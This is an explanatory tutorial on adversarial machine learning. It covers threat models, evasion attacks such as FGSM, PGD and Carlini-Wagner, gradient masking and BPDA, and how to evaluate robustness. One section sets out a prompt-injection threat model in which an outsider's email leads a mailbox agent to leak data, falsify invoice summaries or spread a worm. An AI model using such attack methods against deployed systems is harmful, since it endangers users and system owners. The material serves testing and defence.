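# Adversarial machine learning in practice: testing and hardening models, and how to learn it

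## What adversarial machine learning is, and how a threat is described

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. For example, a spammer might pad a message with harmless words until a filter lets it through, or an outsider might email a company's AI assistant a message containing hidden instructions. Much of the work is attacking one's own model to see how it fails, changing the model or the system around it, and attacking again. This work starts from a threat model, a written statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, because a model that withstands one attacker may fail immediately against another.

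### Models, training and use

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a program sets during training. The program runs the model on examples with known answers and computes the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. It also computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, whether the loss rises or falls as that parameter increases, and how fast. The program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many such steps, the developer usually freezes the parameters and uses the model on new inputs.

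A spam filter small enough to work through by hand shows how an attacker can evade a model. The filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message to get a score s. It turns the score into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and blocks the message if p is above one half. In this example, the weights learned in training are +2.0 for "prize", +1.5 for "click", −1.2 for "meeting", −0.9 for "attached" and −1.6 for "regards". A message with "prize" and "click" scores 3.5, so p is 0.97 and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds the other three words, the score drops to −0.2 and p to 0.45, and the message gets through with "prize" and "click" still in it.

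The loss for a spam message is −ln p, and the spammer has raised it from 0.03 to 0.80. The spammer did this by changing the input while the parameters stayed fixed, whereas training changes the parameters to lower the loss on fixed examples. The same gradient calculation works for both purposes, and most of the attacks that researchers have designed against image classifiers since 2013 rely on it.

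A language model is a much larger function of the same kind. Developers train its billions of parameters to predict the next piece of a text, then train it further to follow instructions. Its input is one text containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any documents the application has fetched. An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, email or code. A program runs the model, reads the output to see which tool to call, calls that tool, adds the result to the input and runs the model again.

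### Where the field ends

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. It excludes ordinary inaccuracy and treats attacks on the platforms that models run on as a matter for conventional cybersecurity.

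Ordinary inaccuracy includes failures caused by shifts in the data. A fraud model trained on last year's payments does worse after shopping habits change, and a road-sign classifier does worse in snow. Nobody chose those inputs to hurt the model, so its average accuracy on fresh data is a fair measure of the damage. That average is misleading when someone attacks the model. If a classifier errs on one ordinary input in a thousand, an attacker who can find the inputs it gets wrong will send only those. Testers therefore look for the worst input an attacker can reach, and a model that copes well with snow may still do badly on that input.

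Conventional software security deals mostly with defects, such as a forgotten check on the length of an input, that a patch can fix. The toy spam filter has no such defect, since its code does exactly what its author wrote. Language models do have something close to a classic flaw. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, they take in data and instructions through one channel, and a similar flaw lies behind SQL injection, an attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Database programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, but as of 2025 Vassilev and colleagues knew of no defence that fully protects language models.

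The widely used learning algorithms also lack the kind of formal proof that shows many ciphers to be secure under stated conditions, although proofs do exist for particular inputs and small changes to them. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a proof, modelled on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, as support for having operators monitor and update AI systems continuously.

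Red teaming is an organised attempt, by people or programs, to make one's own system fail. A red team may use adversarial machine learning, but it may also phish an employee or look for a leaked password. Adversarial machine learning also includes much that red teams don't do, such as developing training methods and working on the mathematics of guarantees.

### From spam filters to agents

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of adversarial machine learning, traces the field to work on spam filtering in 2004, though newcomers often date it from 2014. In January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed at a conference at MIT that one machine-learning filter could defeat another by learning which words to add to a message. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues that same year, and Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek soon after, studied this kind of attack on linear filters, which add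 up word weights. They found that a few well-chosen changes could get spam through and leave it readable.

In 2005, spammers began putting their text inside images, where text filters could not find it. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. The spammers then laid random noise over the letters, much like the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Biggio and Roli use this history to argue that designers should simulate attacks and fix the weaknesses they expose before a system goes into service, because responding only to attacks already seen gives no protection against new ones. "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?", a 2006 paper by Marco Barreno and colleagues, supplied much of the vocabulary for this work. It sorted attacks into those that interfere with training and those that only exploit the finished model.

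For some years many researchers hoped that non-linear models would resist attacks better than linear ones. In 2013 two groups independently ended that hope. Both treated the attack as an optimisation problem and used the gradient to solve it. Battista Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines (a family of classifiers then widely used) and small neural networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make deep image-recognition networks give wrong answers. They called such an input an "adversarial example", coining the term. Deep networks had just begun to dominate computer vision, which partly explains both the rush of interest and the mistaken date given for the field's beginning. By 2017 Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 papers on the subject from two years. In July 2024 Vassilev and colleagues found more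 than 11,000 published since 2021.

Language models brought new kinds of attacker. Once the public had chatbots, from late 2022, users looked for wordings, called jailbreaks, that would make a model break its developer's rules. Developers then connected models to web pages, documents and mailboxes. This let third parties attack a user without access to the user's account, by planting instructions in something the model would read, which is called prompt injection. At first, planted instructions could only spoil output such as a summary, but they can make an agent run code or send email.

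### Sorting attacks by stage, goal and knowledge

An attack happens either while a model is being trained or while it is in use, and the NIST taxonomy groups attackers' goals into four categories. An availability attack makes the system slow or useless for other people. An integrity attack makes it produce what the attacker wants. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data, the model or the documents it can access. Misuse, which Vassilev and colleagues add for generative models, means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce.

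| Attack | Stage | Usual goal | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, by adversarial examples | Use | Integrity | Control of the input |
| Data poisoning | Training | Availability or integrity | Control of some training data |
| Backdoor | Training, then use | Integrity | Control of training data or the model, and later of an input |
| Energy-latency attack | Use | Availability | Queries |
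| Membership inference | Use | Privacy | Queries |
| Model extraction | Use | Privacy | Queries |
| Jailbreak | Use | Misuse | Queries |
| Prompt injection | Use | Integrity, privacy or availability | Control of something the model reads |

Poisoning corrupts the training data or the model itself, and a backdoor is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates. An energy-latency attack sends inputs that make the system use unusual amounts of time and power. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data. Model extraction copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. Usage varies between communities. NIST uses "indirect prompt injection" for planted instructions and counts jailbreaks among "direct" prompting attacks, so a figure for "prompt injection" can refer to either planted instructions or jailbreaks.

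Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. Biggio and Roli write this knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X is the set of features the model uses, f is the learning algorithm and w is the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A typical gray-box attacker knows X and f, collects a substitute data set from a similar source, trains a copy of the model on it and designs attacks against the copy. These attacks often work on the original too. A black-box attacker has only the model's answers to queries.

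They argue that even that attacker knows more than the name suggests. Someone trying to get malware past a detector must at least know whether it inspects a program's code or monitors the program as it runs. Adding code that never executes may fool a detector that inspects code, but it won't affect one that monitors behaviour.

Testers often assume white-box access, even though real attackers don't have it for many deployed systems. They do this to see how bad an attack could get, and because secrets leak and copies of a model are easy to train. When a developer has published a model's parameters, real attackers do have white-box access.

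### Shared catalogues

NIST finished the current edition of its taxonomy in March 2025, after a first version in January 2024. For this edition, NIST restructured the part on generative AI and added an index of attacks and mitigations. Each attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion or NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection, so that two teams can check that they mean the same attack. NIST gives agents only a short section and describes security research on them as still in its early stages.

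NIST released the successor, Special Publication 2400-102, as a draft on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft keeps the earlier hierarchy of stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), it now focuses on attacks on agentic systems and their mitigations, and it has a separate index for those attacks. It uses the term "SI systems" throughout because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the change leaves existing legal definitions alone for now.

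A taxonomy classifies possible attacks but gives less idea of how attackers combine them. MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base from the American non-profit MITRE, groups techniques by the stage of an intrusion at which an attacker would use them, and includes case studies. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers trained a copy of the machine-learning model in Proofpoint's email protection and used what they learned from the copy to get past the real product. In another, researchers found a universal way to evade Cylance's malware detector. Both were demonstrations that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

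OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes ranked lists of ten risks for development teams with little time. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first. It also includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more permissions than its task requires. This largely determines how much harm an attack can do, though it is not an attack itself. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) discusses OWASP's separate list for agents. A team can use all of these catalogues to check that it has forgotten nothing, but it has to write a threat model to identify which attackers its particular system has.

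### A threat model for a card-fraud classifier

A hypothetical bank uses a classifier to score every online card payment and decline the suspicious ones. The classifier uses the amount, the kind of shop, the time, the device, the delivery address and the cardholder's past spending. The bank blocks a card after the first decline, or after five payments in a day.

The attacker is a ring that has bought 2,000 stolen card numbers. It wants money, so its goal is a specific integrity violation, getting the classifier to pass fraud as honest. It would earn nothing by making honest payments fail. The ring knows roughly which features banks use and what sort of model they favour. It doesn't have the model's parameters or the bank's records, but it learns whether each attempt is approved or declined. With at most five attempts per card, it can collect no more than 10,000 of these results, and it loses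 a card with every decline.

The ring can choose the amount, shop, time and device for a payment, but it cannot change the cardholder's history. In image research, the perturbation budget (the largest change the threat model allows) is usually small enough that a person would not notice the change. Nobody looks at card payments that way, so the limit on the ring's changes is that the payment must still be worth making.

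For that reason the bank should measure the money lost to fraud. Suppose 8% of fraudulent €600 payments get through. A ring that keeps using each card until the bank blocks it can expect 0.08 + 0.08² + … + 0.08⁵ ≈ 0.087 approvals per card, worth about €52. If the ring cuts its payments to €120 and 60% of those get through, it can expect 0.6 + 0.6² + … + 0.6⁵ ≈ 1.38 approvals per card, worth about €166. (Both sums treat the attempts as independent, which real ones would not quite be.) On a test set of old frauds, all near €600, the classifier would still catch 92%, so the test would not reveal that the loss had tripled.

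The bank also lists the threats it leaves out. An employee who leaks the model's parameters would give the ring white-box access, so that case needs a separate threat model. Poisoning is out of scope unless the bank retrains on recent payments whose labels the ring can influence. The conventional security team handles theft of the customer database.

Some field evidence suggests that attackers of this sort favour simple, practical methods. In a study described by Vassilev and colleagues, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation. However, the study would have missed more refined attacks that fooled the detector outright, because the detector would not have marked them as uncertain. In a separate case, according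 to US prosecutors, a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition service as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

### A threat model for an assistant that reads email

Another example is an agent with access to a user's mailbox. It summarises incoming messages, searches old ones, drafts replies and can send mail without asking. The attacker could be anyone who knows the user's email address. The user is honest and is the victim of the attack.

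The attacker may want the assistant to send a contract or a password-reset link to an outside address, which would violate privacy. Or the attacker may want it to summarize an invoice falsely so that the user pays the wrong account, which would violate integrity. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a message that spreads as a worm by making the assistant send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list.

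This attacker cannot see the mailbox or the developer's instructions. But she can subscribe to the same assistant, connect it to her own mailbox and test her attack there, with almost no consequences if a test fails. Her message can be any length, in any language, and can include attachments and text that the mail program does not display, but it has to get past the spam filter. She cannot type into the user's conversation with the assistant or alter the model.

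The attacker succeeds if private data leave the account, or if the assistant sends mail or changes a summary on her instructions. An attack success rate that would be very good for the bank is alarming here. If she writes to 10,000 users and the assistant obeys one time in a thousand, ten mailboxes leak. A thief who has the user's password is out of scope, as is a user who wants help writing phishing mail. That user is also an attacker, but the goal is misuse, which requires different tests.

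### One test under two threat models

Suppose testers find that, for both systems, an attack needs 50,000 queries before it first succeeds. The bank is then safe from that attack by that ring, because 2,000 cards yield at most 10,000 answers. If the attack needed only 1,000 queries, the ring could find a working pattern after using up between 200 and 1,000 cards, then use it on the rest. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though that may not hold for payments, where the ring controls only a handful of fields.

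The same 50,000 hardly matters for the email assistant. The attacker can automate her test attempts on her own account, then send the wording that works to every user of the product. A limit on queries per account slows her down, but she can open more accounts.

Jailbreak tests can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a developer types several hundred forbidden requests into the assistant and it refuses them all. That is good evidence that it can resist a malicious user, but little evidence that it can resist the outsider, who need not ask for anything forbidden. For example, the assistant should forward an invoice when its user asks, and doing so is harmful only when the request comes from the outsider.

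## Adversarial examples and how they are used as tests

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong. Researchers worked out the exact definition on image classifiers. Suppose a classifier f gives an image x its correct label y. A change δ turns x into an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the perturbation budget. The new pixel values must also be valid, which usually means between 0 and 1. This attack is untargeted, because any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong label t, so the first condition becomes f(x + δ) = t.

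The two usual measures of size are L∞, the largest change to any single number in the input, and L2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Two changes with nearly the same L2 size can have very different L∞ sizes. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If an attacker shifts each number by 8/255, or about 0.031, the change is hard to see. Its L∞ size is 0.031 and its L2 size is 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white instead gives nearly the same L2 size, 1.73, but an L∞ size of 1. A budget is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says which measure it uses.

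The budget also has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, criticise an earlier evaluation that reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.7. The accuracy was that high only because the attack was weak. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can get 70% of identical images right.

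To test a model, an engineer attacks each image in a test set and reports the robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still gets right. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was too weak. The reported figure is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

### The worst change to a linear model

For a linear model, the search for an adversarial example is exact. One such model has weights (2, −3, 1) and a bias of −0.7, and assigns an input to class A if its score is above zero and to class B otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.1, 0.3) scores 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.3, so it belongs to class A.

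With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker can change each number by up to 0.1. She lowers the numbers with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, which gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.2). The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6, from 0.3 to −0.3, and the class flips. The largest possible drop is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so this input is safe at any budget below 0.05. Under L2, the score falls fastest when the input moves in the direction opposite to the weight vector. The largest possible drop is then ε × √(4 + 9 + 1), or about 3.74ε, so the attacker needs a budget of just over 0.08 to flip the class.

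If she instead moved each number up or down by 0.1 at random, two of the eight possible combinations would flip the class, so random tampering would work a quarter of the time. With thousands of inputs, it almost never works. If there are n weights, all equal to w, the chosen change moves the score by εnw. Random changes mostly cancel, so they typically move it by only εw√n. The chosen change therefore moves the score √n times as far, or about 55 times as far for the small photograph.

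In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested a small network trained on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 grey images of handwritten digits. Changes chosen to fool it, averaging 0.058 per pixel, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise about five times as large made it misclassify 5% of them. A model's tolerance of noise is therefore a very poor guide to how it will perform against an attacker.

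### From one step to many

A neural network is not linear, but close to a given input its loss is approximately so: L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. That is the linear problem again, with g in place of the weights. Under an L∞ budget the best change moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient calculation. In the linear example, with the loss −ln p from the spam filter, the gradient g is about −0.43 × (2, −3, 1). Its signs are (−, +, −), so FGSM finds the same change worked out by hand. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM caused a simple linear classifier to misclassify 99.9% of images and a neural network to misclassify 89.4%. The network's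 average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

The approximation gets worse further from x, and a single large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around x.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every number by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
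4. Project the result back into the budget and the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often for 20 to 100 rounds.
6. Start again from another random point, and count the image as a failure if any run produces a wrong label.

Under L∞, projecting means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Suppose a pixel began at 0.50, ε is 0.03, and the pixel is now 0.525. A step of 0.01 would take it to 0.535, so the program sets it to 0.530. Under L2, the program steps along the gradient itself, and if the total change is then longer than ε, it scales the whole change down to that length.

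Mądry and colleagues ran these attacks on two networks they had trained to resist PGD. One classified MNIST digits, and the other classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
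| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

Each column shows results for a single network. On CIFAR-10, a tester who used only FGSM would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times for a handful of images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses, and none did much better than the rest. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This conjecture holds only where the gradients are informative. Some defences make them uninformative, which is one reason testers now use sets of varied attacks such as AutoAttack.

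### The smallest change, and attacks without gradients

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reverses the problem and searches for the smallest change that works. Its attack minimises the size of δ plus c times a penalty, which stays positive until the target label's logit (its raw score, before conversion to a probability) exceeds all the others. A binary search finds the smallest c that still succeeds. The attack writes each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searches over w, which keeps the pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded on every image. The second network's logits were so large that its probabilities were almost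 exactly 0 or 1, and the gradients of those probabilities rounded to zero. Earlier attacks that relied on those gradients failed, but the new attack used the gradients of the logits, which were still usable. The attack returns a distance for each image, so a tester can estimate robust accuracy at many budgets from one run.

An attacker who cannot calculate gradients can estimate them by querying the model. If the model returns scores, four queries reveal the weights of the linear model above. The attacker queries the original input, then raises each number by 0.1 in turn, which changes the score by +0.2, −0.3 and +0.1. The small photograph would take 3,073 queries per gradient this way, so practical attacks sample a limited number of directions. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original, keeping it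 just on the wrong side of the boundary. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) lists these two methods as score-based and decision-based attacks.

A gray-box attacker can instead run a gradient attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues trained substitutes for malware detectors on only 100 samples, labelled by the detectors themselves. Attacks on the substitutes evaded the originals almost as often as direct attacks did. Biggio and Roli note that the same method works against decision trees, which have no useful gradient. But a model may survive a transfer attack only because the substitute was poor. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD, its accuracy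 was 50.0% with direct access and 64.2% when they used an independently trained copy. With a copy that had no training against attacks, it was 86.0%, barely below the network's 87.3% accuracy on unmodified images.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples lie in "pockets", improbable regions that random sampling rarely hits. If so, it is hard to see why networks with different designs so often share the same pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks fail because they are too linear. Designers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easy to train, but many tiny changes to the input then add up, as in the example with equal weights.

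The success of FGSM supports the linear explanation of adversarial examples, since the method approximates the model's loss as linear. Goodfellow and colleagues also found wide, continuous stretches of wrong answers along the attack direction. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and a much less linear model both erred, they agreed only 54.3% of the time.

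*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the strict version of the linearity hypothesis. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and the paper found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces. The path between them also crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. But a network's slope can stay nearly the same across many pieces. Carlini and Wagner found that the target label's logit rose almost linearly on the way to their adversarial examples, with a correlation above 0.9. Linearity seems to hold as a rough description, but it doesn't explain why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit.

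Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers can be fooled because they learn patterns that do predict the class but that an attacker can reverse with changes too small to notice. For example, a classifier might average 10,000 numbers from each image. Each number is +0.02 on average for cats and −0.02 for dogs, but it varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a single number is nearly useless for telling them apart. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.005, and a classifier that uses it errs about three times in 100,000. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.04 toward the wrong class, a typical cat's average goes from +0.02 to −0.02, and the classifier gets nearly every image wrong.

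Ilyas and colleagues define such features formally. With labels y = ±1, a feature f(x) is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is called non-robust, and ordinary training does not penalize a model for using it.

The best evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" is an experiment with wrong labels. The researchers altered photographs slightly so that a standard network mistook, say, a dog for a cat, labelled the result "cat", and trained a new network only on such images. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled throughout. The new network still did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It could only have learned this from the small alterations, so they must carry real information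 about what cats look like in photographs. This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because separate networks trained on the same task would pick up many of the same fragile features.

A second experiment has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that a robust network used, and found that ordinary training on these images gave a fairly robust model. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and measured 2.0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, against 61.6% for a network trained on adversarial examples. They attribute the gap to fragile features left in the rebuilt images. Such features may be hard to remove because some of them are entangled with patterns that people recognise (*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, 2021).

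Fragile features do not account for every adversarial example. Crawford and colleagues also studied "adversarial bugs", examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way from different random starts. After random crops, flips, small rotations and colour shifts, ordinary PGD examples kept their false label 95% of the time, whereas 86% of the bugs returned to the correct label. Bugs made up a sizable share of successful attacks at small budgets, while examples based on fragile features dominated at larger ones. A tester who relies on transfer attacks will miss the bugs because they do not transfer.

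### Objects, malware and tables

A limit on pixel changes suits digital images, but many attackers face other limits. To cover those cases, the definition can replace the budget with S(x), the set of inputs that the attacker can actually produce from x. Every input in S(x) must still have the same right answer as x, and an adversarial example is an input in S(x) that the model gets wrong.

For a physical object, lighting and camera angle alter every pixel, often by more than ε, and a slight rotation can undo an adversarial change. Attackers therefore maximise the average loss over many simulated views. Researchers used this approach to 3D-print a turtle that a Google image classifier classified as a rifle from almost any angle. The change can also be easy to see. McAfee researchers stuck a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed-limit sign, and a Tesla with an older Mobileye camera system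 sped up to 50 mph over the limit. For an attack like this, S(x) has to describe where a sticker can go and how large it can be. Nick Frosst of Google Brain has pointed out that removing a stop sign is much easier than disguising it, so the threat model should include a reason for an attacker to choose the disguise.

Malware has to keep working after the attacker changes it. Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors that counted about 100 keywords in PDF files. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so they only allowed the counts to increase. With five to ten additions, almost every malicious file evaded a linear detector set to flag 0.5% of harmless files. They also limited the number of added keywords to represent the attacker's effort, since no one would notice the additions.

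Neural networks at first looked much safer in this experiment. Their output was flat far from the decision boundary, so the search had no slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, and many more attacks succeeded. Some detectors use features, such as counts of short byte sequences, that are hard to turn back into a file, so an attack on the feature values may describe a file that nobody can build.

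Each field in a tabular record must be valid on its own and consistent with the others. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested a decision-tree model that detects network intrusions from four fields: bytes sent, longest gap between packets, protocol and connection state. The model gives each possible state its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack designed for images, changed 81.8% of 1,000 predictions, partly by writing numbers as high as 247,739 into those columns. After the researchers repaired its records so that each had a whole number of bytes, one protocol and one state, the attack changed 42.9% of predictions. A2PM, an attack that follows the table's rules from the start, changed 89.2% and took 0.17 seconds, compared with more than three minutes for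 HopSkipJump.

Their tool, AURORA, discounts successes that rely on invalid or far-fetched records, which reduces the 81.8% to 0.12%. The 0.12% is a weighted score, not the share of valid records. AURORA then rates the model from 0 to 100. With the image attacks in their original form, the model scored 83, or "very robust". With attacks suited to tables, it scored 65 on average, and 13 when Silva and colleagues counted only the most effective attack for each goal. The average includes an attack that found no adversarial examples, so adding useless attacks would improve the model's rating. The 13 is more informative because a real attacker would use whichever attack works best.

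Even the 89.2% may overestimate real evasion. The validity rules check each field separately, and Silva and colleagues leave relations between fields to future work, so a record can pass with a combination of protocol, state and byte count that no real connection would produce. The experiment also altered rows in a table rather than network traffic, so it doesn't show whether an intruder could produce those rows and still carry out the intrusion.

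## What makes a robustness test trustworthy

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness because an input can be changed in far too many ways to test them all. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so a tester would almost certainly conclude that the system never fails. Those odds don't apply to an attacker who searches for failures instead of trying inputs at random.

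Testers also tend to stop too early. People who have worked hard on a defence are inclined to believe in it once the first attacks fail. Carlini and colleagues ask them to try as hard as possible to break the defence at that point.

### Gradient masking

A defence can stop gradient attacks by making the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. Suppose the developer of the linear model with weights (2, −3, 1) and a bias of −0.7 adds a step that rounds every input number to the nearest tenth. The input (0.5, 0.1, 0.3) still scores 0.3, but rounding erases any tiny change to it. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD (the multi-step gradient attack) never moves if it starts from that input. The attack fails, even though (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) still scores −0.3 and flips the class.

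An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get past it. She runs the model with the rounding in place but calculates the gradient as if the rounding left its input unchanged. The result is slightly wrong but points in a useful direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this method, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It works whenever the attacker can find a smooth approximation of a step that has no useful gradient.

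Rounding is only one way to mask a gradient. Some defences alter each image at random before classifying it, so the gradient changes from run to run. The attacker can respond by averaging the gradient over many random draws, as attackers on physical objects average over camera angles. Other defences clean the image through a long chain of computations, which makes the gradient vanishingly small or extremely large. The attacker can respond by restricting the search to images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged.

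Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted for 2018. The developers claimed that all nine resisted white-box attackers, but had not proved it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. One of the broken defences resized and padded each image at random. Its developers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their best attack and had dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues ran the stronger attack, accuracy fell to zero.

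Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training (training on attacks generated as the model learns), it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding, as Mądry and colleagues had done it, kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, and the model had learned to resist only that weakened attack.

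The original results for thermometer encoding already contained a clue. Adversarial examples transferred from another model had cut accuracy to 67%, while the direct white-box attack had left it at 80%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a direct attack that does worse must be a poor one. Athalye and colleagues list five such warning signs:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack.
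- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Researchers then began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network and argued that the five signs do not cover every case of masking. Any one of the signs is therefore a good reason to distrust a result, but a result that shows none of them may still be unreliable.

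### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Carlini and colleagues think tests without one have very limited value, because developers tuned existing attacks on existing models and a new defence may disrupt them by accident. They borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the system works and lacks only a small secret, such as a key. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and the attacker must not be able to work it out from queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

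*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also contains a long checklist, in which each item would have exposed a flaw in some published test. Several items check whether the attack itself is working:

- Double the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the attack had not finished.
- Raise the budget until accuracy falls to the level of guessing, and plot the whole curve.
- Try at least one attack that uses no gradients, and one that sees only the final label.
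- Switch the defence off, or fix its random numbers, and confirm that the attack then succeeds.
- Do not rely on the attack that the model trained against.

For small colour images at a budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect a white-box attack to need 100 to 1,000 steps and say a black-box attack may need more than 100,000 queries. They also warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not pass them all.

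The warning proved justified the next year. By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose 13 defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them. They picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many defences fail in general. However, they chose them before knowing the outcomes and reported every case. The teams that built the defences all acknowledged that the attacks worked, except one that did not reply.

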